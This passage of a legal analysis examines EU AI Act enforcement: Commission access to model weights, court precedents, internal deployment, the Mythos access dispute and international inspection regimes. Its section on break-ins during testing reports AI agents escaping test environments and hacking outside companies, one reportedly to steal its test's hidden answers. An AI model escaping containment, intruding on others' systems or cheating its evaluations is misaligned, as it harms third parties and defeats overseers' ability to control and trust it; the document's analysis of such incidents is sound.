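The refusal raises the probability from 20% to 56%. This is a strong reason to keep investigating and may help justify an urgent restriction, but it is a poor basis for declaring a company guilty.

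The difference between the two rules is smaller for documents. Article 53 requires a provider to give its technical documentation to the AI Office on request, so a provider that withholds it breaches that duty as well as ignoring the request. A company that is outside the Code of Practice and provides no evidence has little reason to expect the Commission to presume that it complies. But to prove what a model can do, the Commission still needs evidence such as tests of the public version, incident reports or a whistleblower's log.

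### Secrecy and excessive demands

Trade secrecy is a weak defence, as SEP found when it had to hand over its gas contract. Boreal can use it to argue for a safer kind of access, but not to refuse access altogether.

A provider has a better chance of success if it argues that the Commission asked for too much, though Meta made a similar argument and lost. In May 2020, during a competition investigation, the Commission ordered Meta's Irish company to hand over every document that three executives had written or received in a certain period if it contained any term on a list. The terms included common phrases such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023) reports that Meta objected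 that the terms would catch many irrelevant or private documents, and called the demand a "fishing expedition".

The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected the challenge in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20). The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), explains that the Commission may demand only necessary information, but that information counts as necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it asked, that the information might help it establish a breach. Meta had criticised some of the search terms as examples and argued that going through them all was unreasonable. The court reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed that the rest were lawful.

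In its grounds of appeal, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), Meta challenged the court's view that nobody can call documents irrelevant before running the search. It argued that the Commission had known in advance what its search would produce.

In February 2026, Advocate General Rantos advised the court to dismiss Meta's appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta*, 2026). He considered that numbers alone cannot show whether a demand is necessary, and that the Commission has some freedom to choose how it investigates. His opinion does not bind the court.

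Boreal could avoid Meta's mistake by objecting to an access decision item by item. It would probably fail if it called the whole decision excessive. It might succeed against a demand for the weights if it explained why doing the retraining itself, as it offered, would answer the same question.

Boreal would also have two arguments that Meta lacked. Article 78 of the AI Act limits requests to data that is "strictly necessary", which sounds stricter than the "necessary" standard in competition law. And if the Commission is checking compliance, it must show that the information it had already gathered was insufficient.

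Meta did better in negotiations than in court. In May 2020, after talks with Meta, the Commission replaced its earlier decision with a narrower one that refined the search terms and covered fewer people. A provider that offers a workable alternative early may get a similar result without suing.

The provider of an older model that has until August 2027 to comply may be able to argue that its duties do not apply yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models are already subject to enforcement.

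### The right not to admit a breach

In 1989, the Court of Justice held in *Orkem v Commission* (374/87) that the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission has to prove the infringement itself. Orkem, a French chemical company, did not have to describe how members of a suspected cartel had shared out sales quotas. A company must still answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove the case against it.

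The same principle should apply under the AI Act, although the Act does not mention it. The Commission may ask Boreal which hacking tests it ran, on which versions of the model and with what results, but it may not require Boreal to explain why it decided to break Article 55. A careful official can usually rewrite such a question as several factual ones.

*Orkem* is even less useful against an access decision. Like documents, weights and source code exist before the Commission asks for them, and Boreal admits nothing by letting evaluators use them. If the model then breaks into a test network, the evaluators have measured its behaviour and Boreal has still admitted nothing, though the result may be very damaging to the company.

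### Letters to and from lawyers

EU law also protects some communications between a company and its lawyers. In 1982, the Court of Justice held in *AM & S Europe v Commission* (155/79) that a communication is protected only if it concerns the client's rights of defence and the lawyer is independent and entitled to practise in a member state. In 2010, in a case brought by companies in the AKZO group, it confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers is not protected.

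An American developer may be able to withhold its general counsel's legal advice from an opponent in an American court but not from the Commission. The same may be true of advice from an American law firm, unless the lawyer is also qualified in the EU.

The privilege can cover a document that a company prepared exclusively to get legal advice for its defence. It does not cover a model or its training logs, and a company cannot make an ordinary test report privileged by sending a copy to its lawyer. After a serious incident, Boreal could ask outside European lawyers to direct the internal investigation and then claim privilege for the report. The Commission would still be entitled to the underlying logs, and should ask for those rather than dispute access to the lawyers' analysis.

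### When foreign law forbids an answer

If a provider is based outside the EU, its own country's law may forbid what the Commission demands, for example through export controls. Article 92 has no exception for this. If it did, a foreign government could shield its companies from inspection by passing a law against cooperation.

EU judges have already shown little sympathy for the argument. In 2024 the Commission inspected European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails that were stored on servers in China. The companies said that Chinese law prevented them from complying and asked the General Court to suspend the demand. The court's president refused, and was not persuaded that Chinese law made compliance impossible. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against handing evidence to foreign courts did not prevent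 American courts from ordering a French company to produce it.

A genuine conflict with foreign law could still reduce a fine. Boreal would have the strongest case for a reduction if it had promptly applied for any licence it needed, shown the Commission the exact prohibition and offered whatever access remained lawful. A company that cited foreign law only after the deadline would have a much weaker case.

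### Going to court

A provider should get a chance to object before the Commission adopts an access decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page quotes the rule giving model providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. That article, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds of a measure and tell the company what remedies it has. The authority must also give the company at least 10 working days to comment beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent. These rules were written for product inspectors, and the Commission might argue that they do not cover a request for access, but the wording "any measure, decision or order" favours the provider.

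The provider has two months from receiving the decision, plus a short extension for distance, to ask the General Court to annul it. The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page shows.

It is less clear whether a provider can challenge the August letters that Mätzler described, because in competition law a company normally cannot challenge a simple request. But the AI Act requires the provider to answer, so a court should probably accept a challenge. A provider that waits until the Commission fines it may be told that it should have sued earlier.

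A provider that sues must still comply with the decision in the meantime unless the court's president suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the provider has to show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, which the president then weighs against the public interest. Boreal could argue that a leak of its training method would be irreversible. The Commission would reply that its staff have a duty of secrecy and that a leak is only a possibility.

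Meta won a partial suspension in this way. It sued on 15 July 2020, and on 29 October the president suspended the demand until the Commission set up a special procedure for documents unrelated to Meta's business that contained sensitive personal data. The Commission then created a virtual data room, where a few investigators reviewed those documents with Meta's lawyers present and chose which to put on the file. Ordinary business documents did not get this protection. On that evidence, a judge is more likely to order better safeguards for Boreal's weights than to keep evaluators away from them.

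The General Court ruled on the main challenge in May 2023, almost three years after Meta sued. In that time an AI developer would have replaced its model several times, so the early decision on suspension matters more to a provider than the final judgment.

The safest course for most providers is to comply and challenge the access decision in court at the same time. If the court later annuls the decision, the Commission should not be able to use the results as evidence, though its staff will still know what they learned. A provider that refuses access and then loses in court will also have to pay a fine. It can challenge the fine too, but the court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

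### The American response to European fines

The largest cost of a fine may fall on European companies that have nothing to do with AI, because the US could respond with tariffs. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. President Trump responded that the US would open a Section 301 investigation into the EU and was considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the US government considers unfair.

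CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers. The threat was credible because he had just decided to impose duties of at least 10% on goods from around 60 nations (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026). The AI Office's powers took effect about a week later.

The EU exports goods worth roughly €500 billion a year to the US. One extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to

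€500 billion × 1% = €5 billion a year,

more than eight times the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. American importers would bear part of that cost, but European exporters would also lose sales.

The European Commission fined Google despite years of American complaints, so threats alone would probably not stop it from fining an AI company. But such threats do give it another reason to settle disputes quietly. The Commission's FAQ on the Act already describes informal compliance dialogues as its first choice, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

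A fine for refusing access may be easier to defend in Washington than one for weak safety work, because the Commission only has to show that its request was lawful and the company refused. The Commission could also keep the fine small. But a fine of €20 million is about nine hours' revenue for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which might choose to pay it to avoid sharing its model weights. The Commission would then have to threaten the company's access to the European market, which would probably anger the American government even more than a large fine.

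## Models not released in the EU and the case of Mythos

The AI Office has the clearest right to examine a model when its developer offers it in the EU. But developers often use their most capable models internally for months before release, or offer them only to a few partners, who may all be outside the EU. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release. A model may already be dangerous during this time, and the AI Office may have no right to examine it.

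This problem came up twice in 2026. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations. Anthropic also offered its Mythos model to selected partners but did not at first give the EU access.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, which has to happen "in the course of a commercial activity".

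A provider can place a model on the market without releasing it to the public. If Boreal, the invented company, sells access to one bank in Frankfurt, it has placed its model on the EU market, because the Act sets no minimum number of customers. Selling access only to ten American companies probably would not count.

The Act also has several exemptions for research:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development.
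- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

### The case against covering internal use

The simplest argument that a company's own use of a model is not covered is that the legislators included own use in the rules for AI systems but left the same words out for models. Recital 97 supports this reading. It says that providers' duties should begin once their models are on the market, and should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

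The Act is also largely a product law, and a model that stays inside the company is hard to describe as a product. A company that faces large fines should be able to tell from the wording whether a rule applies to it. A court might therefore hesitate to interpret "placing on the market" as covering such a model.

### The case for covering it

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, suggests two ways to deal with the missing words. One is to read "commercial activity" broadly. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation includes use in a company's own business. On this reading, a developer could place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give this some support, because they list a model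 used for internal processes as an example of market placement. But read with recital 97, that example probably covers only processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights.

Pistillo admits that the broad reading strains the natural meaning of the phrase. That reading would also leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", although the legislators used both terms.

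His other argument, also from recital 97, is better. The recital treats a model as being on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Suppose Boreal builds a coding agent on an unreleased model, and its engineers in Dublin use the agent. The agent is an AI system that Boreal has supplied for its own use in the EU, so Boreal has arguably put it into service. The model would then count as being on the market. This could cover a lot of internal use, because a model usually needs tools and software around it to do much work.

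But the argument depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. Pistillo relies on much the same principle when he rejects a wider research exemption suggested by recital 109, so Boreal's lawyers could use that principle against him. They could also quote recital 97's sentence about purely internal processes. The answer might then depend on what the agent does. The model is outside the Act if the agent only books meeting rooms, but if the agent writes the code for Boreal's public chatbot, it is arguably essential to a product that Boreal sells.

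The location of the staff also matters. If only engineers in California use the agent, Boreal has not supplied it for its own use in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so the agent might be covered if someone in Dublin used the code it wrote. But that rule concerns systems, and it is even less clear that the model inside the agent would count as being on the market.

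Pistillo also appeals to the purpose of the law. If the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still cover internal systems built on narrower and usually less dangerous models. That result is odd, but it does not prove that the legislators meant something else.

### How far the research exemptions go

Article 2(6) exempts a model only if scientific research is the sole purpose for which the developer made and uses it, so a developer can't rely on the exemption merely because its internal models do research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. To tell them apart, Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. That law defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a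 year, while product-oriented research can include full-scale production.

By this test, a small model that researchers train with a deliberate fault in order to study it would be exempt, but a model that improves the training of the company's next product would not. Scale is a questionable guide to whether work is scientific, though, since some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. A developer would surely also cite the EU's data protection law, whose broad concept of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work.

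| What Boreal does with the model | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to one bank in Frankfurt | Yes |
| Sells access only to companies in the US, for use there | Probably not |
| Builds it into an agent that engineers in Dublin use to write a public product | Arguable |
| Lets only its engineers in California use that agent | Probably not |
| Trains a small model only to study a deliberate fault | No |
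| Tests a model that it has never deployed | Probably not, unless Boreal later releases it |

The last row needs some explanation. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that arise during development as well as after release. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that these duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading is sensible, because nobody can assess the risks of training after the fact. Once Boreal releases a model in the EU, the Commission can therefore ask what Boreal did while training it. The reading does not help if Boreal never releases the model there, and the Commission may not know whether Boreal will release it until it does.

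California's 2025 law on frontier AI is clearer, because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. EU legislators could add a similar sentence to the AI Act, which would settle most of the argument about recitals.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to The Next Web, the agent did this to steal the hidden answers to its own test. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

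Officials said in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) that the two companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public. Other cases came out later. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test. Soares also reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the Act required about the May incident.

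That acknowledgment implies that the Act can apply to a model during testing. In October, however, a Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example because it also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

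Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

Scannell is probably right on that point. A model is placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face. Article 2 does not treat damage in Europe as a substitute for supply, though that damage may be a good reason to have a rule.

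The Commission has a better argument in Article 2(8), which does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches a real company's servers is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, done to gather reliable data. That sounds like a planned trial, so an accident does not fit it well.

By December the Commission seemed to be considering a different legal argument. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc, said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would argue that the duty to assess risks covers development, and that the companies should have foreseen the danger when they assessed their models. This argument would apply whether or not an escape puts an agent into service. It would be strongest for a model that the company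 already offered in the EU or released there later.

The facts about each model could therefore decide the case. The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship at the time, while Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. If a version of Sol was already available to Europeans, or came from the same training run as a model that was, OpenAI would find the research exemption harder to use. If a company abandons a model after an escape and never releases it, the Commission's case is much weaker. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a related point about market restrictions, telling Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another.

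A fine for the July incidents also has a timing problem, because the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. EU law does not normally allow an authority to punish conduct with a penalty that did not exist at the time. The Commission could avoid this problem by showing that the same failings in risk assessment continued after 2 August, which may be why it asked what the companies had since changed.

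The information requests are easier to justify legally than a fine would be. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer other models in the EU, and the Commission may ask whether their safety practices comply with the Act. It also needs information about an escaped model to find out whether the Act covers it, and it could not check this if a company could refuse to answer by declaring its model exempt.

The experts Soares interviewed did not agree on how far the powers reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, saw no clear consensus on models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believed that the AI Office had the powers it needed but lacked political backing and resources. Yet he described the power to restrict or recall as applying to models "placed on the EU market", and the extra staff he called for would not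 settle whether the powers reach further.

Victims may have to use other laws. Gori pointed to the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. It is unclear whether that defence should work for a company whose own agent escaped, or whether a court would look at what the company had done to prevent the escape. The Commission withdrew its proposal for separate rules on AI liability, and Benifei discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In the US, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny. The lawsuit does not depend on where OpenAI sold the model, and OpenAI says it has no merit.

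### Mythos before August

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to selected partners. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so the EU had reason to want access to it for defence as well as supervision.

The Commission spent the spring asking for access. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that in early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. She nevertheless said the Office's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in Mythos. Without access to the model, the Office presumably relied on published results and whatever Anthropic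 had told it.

On 11 May Politico reported that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access to a new model with cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos. He said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. OpenAI had also begun contacting national governments.

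OpenAI's offer was useful, but it was access for defence, which is different from an inspection. Defenders want to find holes in their own systems before criminals do, and the released model with its ordinary safeguards is enough for that. An inspector also wants to know what the model could do without those safeguards, and may use the findings against the provider. OpenAI could therefore appear more generous than Anthropic without agreeing to anything like an evaluation under Article 92.

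Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded to Anthropic that once the AI Office's enforcement powers started in August, the Commission would ensure that it received access to Mythos "if needed". Sioli likewise said that Anthropic would then come under her Office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. Neither statement settled whether the Act covered a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners. It very probably did if any of those partners was in the EU. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to rely on the disputed arguments about internal use.

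Sioli also hoped that Anthropic would follow the Code of Practice if it released Mythos to the public. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the deadline for sending a Model Report depends on when a model goes on the market, so a signatory that delays a European release can also delay its report.

Unlike some others at the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think the lack of access was an emergency. He said that companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair their software, and he expected a few painful years followed by better security. His argument about defence is reasonable, but a supervisor cannot use it to judge whether Mythos itself is safe.

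### The American order

In June, Anthropic released a later version, Mythos 5, to a limited group of approved partners. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 14 June 2026) reported that an American order had restricted Anthropic's top models to Americans. The Commission objected that excluding Europeans was discriminatory.

The order changed the negotiations, because Anthropic might now be unable to share the model even if it wanted to. The Commission needed the American government to lift or relax the order, or to make an exception, and could not solve the problem by putting more pressure on the company.

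The order may also have weakened the Commission's legal position. If Europeans had never been able to use a model, its provider could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market. A foreign government could then take a model out of the AI Act's reach by forbidding its export. But if some Europeans had used the model before the order, Anthropic had arguably already placed it on the market, and withdrawing it later would not change that.

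An export ban imposed early enough could mean that the company has no duty for the Commission to enforce. A foreign law that forbids a company to answer the Commission's questions is different, because the company is still covered by the Act and has to explain why it cannot comply.

### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 after "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and was testing it. The AFP report, published in the New Indian Express as *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), adds that ENISA had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. By then the US had presumably relaxed its restrictions or made an exception for ENISA.

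The three months in the title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) are measured from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The EU had been asking for Mythos since the spring, so it waited more than three months for access to any version.

Regnier named ENISA, a Greece-based agency that helps EU institutions and governments with cybersecurity, although the headline refers to the EU. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and it cannot fine Anthropic or order a recall. Regnier did not announce that the AI Office had access.

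ENISA's level of access to Mythos 5 is not public. It may have used the model through an API with its normal safeguards, or it may have had a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The word "testing" could describe either, but a failed attack would mean much less if the safeguards were on.

The access was almost certainly voluntary. The Commission itself conducts evaluations under Article 92, although it can appoint outside experts, and Regnier did not say that ENISA was acting in that role. He credited cooperation with Anthropic and did not mention a formal decision. Even in December, the only formal steps towards Anthropic that the Commission mentioned were its information requests.

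Voluntary access also changes how the law protects Anthropic's secrets. Article 78 binds people who are applying the AI Act, and ENISA probably wasn't doing so if it tested Mythos 5 for its own purposes. Its staff still owe the general duty of professional secrecy that binds EU officials. But details such as who may see the results and how long ENISA may keep them probably depend on its agreement with Anthropic.

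### Did the new powers make the difference?

Before 2 August the Commission had little leverage. It could appeal to the Code, complain in public, encourage rivals to be more helpful, and remind Anthropic that the Commission's powers were coming. These methods did not get it access to Mythos in the spring, and Anthropic felt able to turn down a meeting.

ENISA's access was announced 39 days after the powers began, which is consistent with the powers having helped secure it. Anthropic had many European customers, and it might have preferred to choose the terms of access itself before the Commission tried to impose them. A company can give ENISA an API account in the hope of avoiding an argument about its weights.

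But several other things had also changed, and any one of them could have led to the same announcement in September without Article 92. The American restrictions had apparently eased, at least for ENISA. OpenAI was already giving the agency its models, which made Anthropic look worse each month that it did not do the same. And after the break-ins in July, both companies had good reason to appear cooperative.

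Anthropic gave Mythos to ENISA rather than the AI Office, so the new powers may not have been the main reason it shared the model. If Anthropic had mainly feared an access decision, it would probably have given the model to the AI Office, which can recommend one. ENISA was a more comfortable choice for Anthropic because ENISA wanted the model mainly to protect European systems, and Anthropic had given Mythos to its other partners for the same purpose.

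The arrangement may also have suited the Commission. An access decision for Mythos 5 could have led to a lawsuit about whether the model was on the EU market, and the law was so uncertain that the Commission might have lost. Every developer would then have learned from the judgment how to keep a model out of the Commission's reach. Anthropic also had reason to avoid a lawsuit, because a judgment against it could have extended the Act to much of its internal work.

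How much the Commission gained from the agreement depends on its terms, which are unpublished. If Anthropic can end ENISA's access at any time, ENISA has an incentive not to embarrass the company. If ENISA may not share its results with the AI Office, the tests could help protect European networks but would not help the AI Office with supervision. But if the agreement covers future versions, allows tests of the model without its safeguards and lets the AI Office see the results, the Commission may have obtained more by negotiating than a court would have let it demand.

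## How far the EU arrangement is a precedent for international inspection

EU law already provides much of what an international AI inspectorate would need. A supranational body can compel private developers, most of them foreign, to give it access to their proprietary models, and it is legally required to keep what it learns confidential. It is less clear whether this makes the EU a precedent for international inspection, because the Commission has not yet ordered any developer to provide access, and the EU got access to Mythos by negotiation.

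### Who makes the claim

Writers on verifying AI agreements have mostly drawn on examples other than the EU arrangement. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and proposed a new inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons, but does not mention the EU. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) mentions the EU only alongside the US and China, as a place where oversight bodies audit AI. Christoph comes closest to treating the EU arrangement as an international precedent, because he thinks regulators in other countries could build on what the EU finds out.

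Most writing on international inspection is about checking whether a government is keeping a promise, such as not to train models above a certain size. Chips matter more for this than a company's test results. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify such agreements sets three goals: tracking AI chips, checking that they are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying model evaluations.

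Few other jurisdictions offer a comparable precedent, though. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that includes the EU and South Korea, found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose models. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those required an evaluation and applied to the model's developer. These are a provision in South Korea's 2025 framework act and Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act. Article 55(1)(a) makes providers evaluate their own models, so a power like Article 92, which lets an outside authority evaluate them, is probably rarer still.

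### Chemical plants, nuclear sites and voluntary tests

International inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention for almost thirty years. The British energy department's *OPCW inspection guidance* explains that the UK declares certain chemical sites every year and that the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 puts the treaty into British law. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. A state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of a breach. The host must then give the inspectors "managed access", which lets them in while protecting secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

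The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), states accept these safeguards in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement, opens more places to inspectors and allows managed access to protect commercial secrets. The UK's AISI tests only the models that developers choose to show it.

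| | EU, for AI models | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents? | EU member states; developers only by entering the EU market | Each state that joins | Each state that signs | The developer |
| What compels access? | A Commission decision, backed by fines and market restrictions | The treaty, through national law | The state's agreement; the IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council | Nothing |
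| What may inspectors see? | Whatever suits the evaluation, including code and weights | Declared sites; any suspected site in a challenge inspection, minus unrelated secrets | Nuclear material and related sites, minus unrelated secrets | What the developer offers |
| Do they enter sites? | Only if the provider lets them in | Yes | Yes | Only by invitation |
| Who guards secrets? | Commission officials and experts | OPCW staff, and the host during a visit | IAEA staff, and the host during a visit | AISI staff, under their agreement with the developer |
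| Who settles disputes? | The EU courts | The states and the OPCW's governing bodies; a special commission for some breaches of confidentiality | The IAEA's Board, or arbitrators for many disputes | The two sides |

The EU can examine what it inspects more closely than the other inspection regimes can. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. These restrictions are workable because the evidence of a chemical weapon is in tanks, pipes and soil. Inspectors would have almost nothing to examine if an AI developer logged off its computers.

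The treaty's timetable would not suit AI either. A state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border, and must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival. With the shortest notice, it could still have

12 + 108 = 120 hours,

or five days. That is not long to clean up a chemical plant, but it is plenty of time to delete a model or copy it somewhere else. Inspectors may watch the vehicles that leave the site while they wait, but weights can leave through a cable. The EU is even slower, since a provider should normally get ten working days just to comment on a planned access decision. The delay matters less there because a provider usually has no reason to hide that a model on sale exists.

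Companies sometimes invite outsiders in and give them more access than the EU could require. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. But unless a contract or law makes this promise binding, a company could end the access as soon as a visit became embarrassing.

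### Rules that an inspectorate could borrow

An AI treaty could easily copy the EU's graded access. The European Commission can order any level of access, from an API to the weights, as long as it suits the evaluation. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty should, wherever possible, begin with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable. A host that gives them less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern in another way. An AI treaty could combine the EU's range of access with these rules, which would favour offers like the one from Boreal, the invented company, to do the retraining itself.

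The EU and the OPCW both vet the people who see confidential information for conflicts of interest. The Commission asks about ties to developers, while the OPCW looks at nationality and bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from joining a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also requires that a state get at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. An AI inspectorate would need to check both nationality and ties to developers.

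It would then struggle to find staff. In a dispute between the US and China, the nationality rule would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

States have already accepted limits on what inspectors may collect and keep, much like those in Article 78 of the AI Act. Chemical weapons inspectors from the OPCW may request only what they need and may not record unrelated things they learn by accident. They also may not keep material that proves irrelevant, which comes close to the EU's duty to delete. But inspectors can still remember what was in a deleted file. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that programmers can write code that stores and transmits only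 what the job requires. This is a good reason to let software do more of the inspecting for AI than for chemical weapons.

The EU's rule on outside counsel would help if one developer's secrets became evidence against another. I doubt it would work for evidence from spies, since few governments would reveal their sources to advisers picked by a rival.

The most useful EU rule may be that refusing access is an offence in itself. The IAEA has treated refusal similarly. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. An international body probably could not fine OpenAI directly, but its member states could impose the fine under their own laws, much as the UK made it an offence to obstruct OPCW inspectors.

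Developers might lose the chance to claim damages for a leak if a treaty copied the OPCW's rules, which exempt the organisation from liability when its staff breach confidentiality.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines compulsory testing with secrecy in much the same way as the EU. An international body could require tests of models that developers had trained within the treaty's limits. Governments could not access models they had not trained unless the owner agreed. But the body's head could release details to governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Developers would want to know who could challenge that decision.

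### What works only because it is the EU

Much of the EU's power comes from its market. A developer that wants European customers has to accept European supervision, much as a foreign drug maker has to let American inspectors into its factory if it wants to sell medicine in the US. An international body has no market of its own, so its members would have to agree to shut out companies that refused inspection.

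Tech Policy Press's *The EU's real AI leverage* argues that EU standards can spread without an international treaty if meeting them costs a company less than meeting each country's rules separately. According to the article, this would happen mainly in countries that import AI. A treaty, however, would depend most on the countries that build AI.

Inspecting Mistral would be a better precedent for a treaty than inspecting OpenAI, because France helped write the AI Act and accepted that the Commission would supervise French models. OpenAI is a US company, so to it the EU is just a large foreign regulator, and the Commission's authority over 27 member states makes little difference. However, Mistral's models are probably not the ones that worry other governments most.

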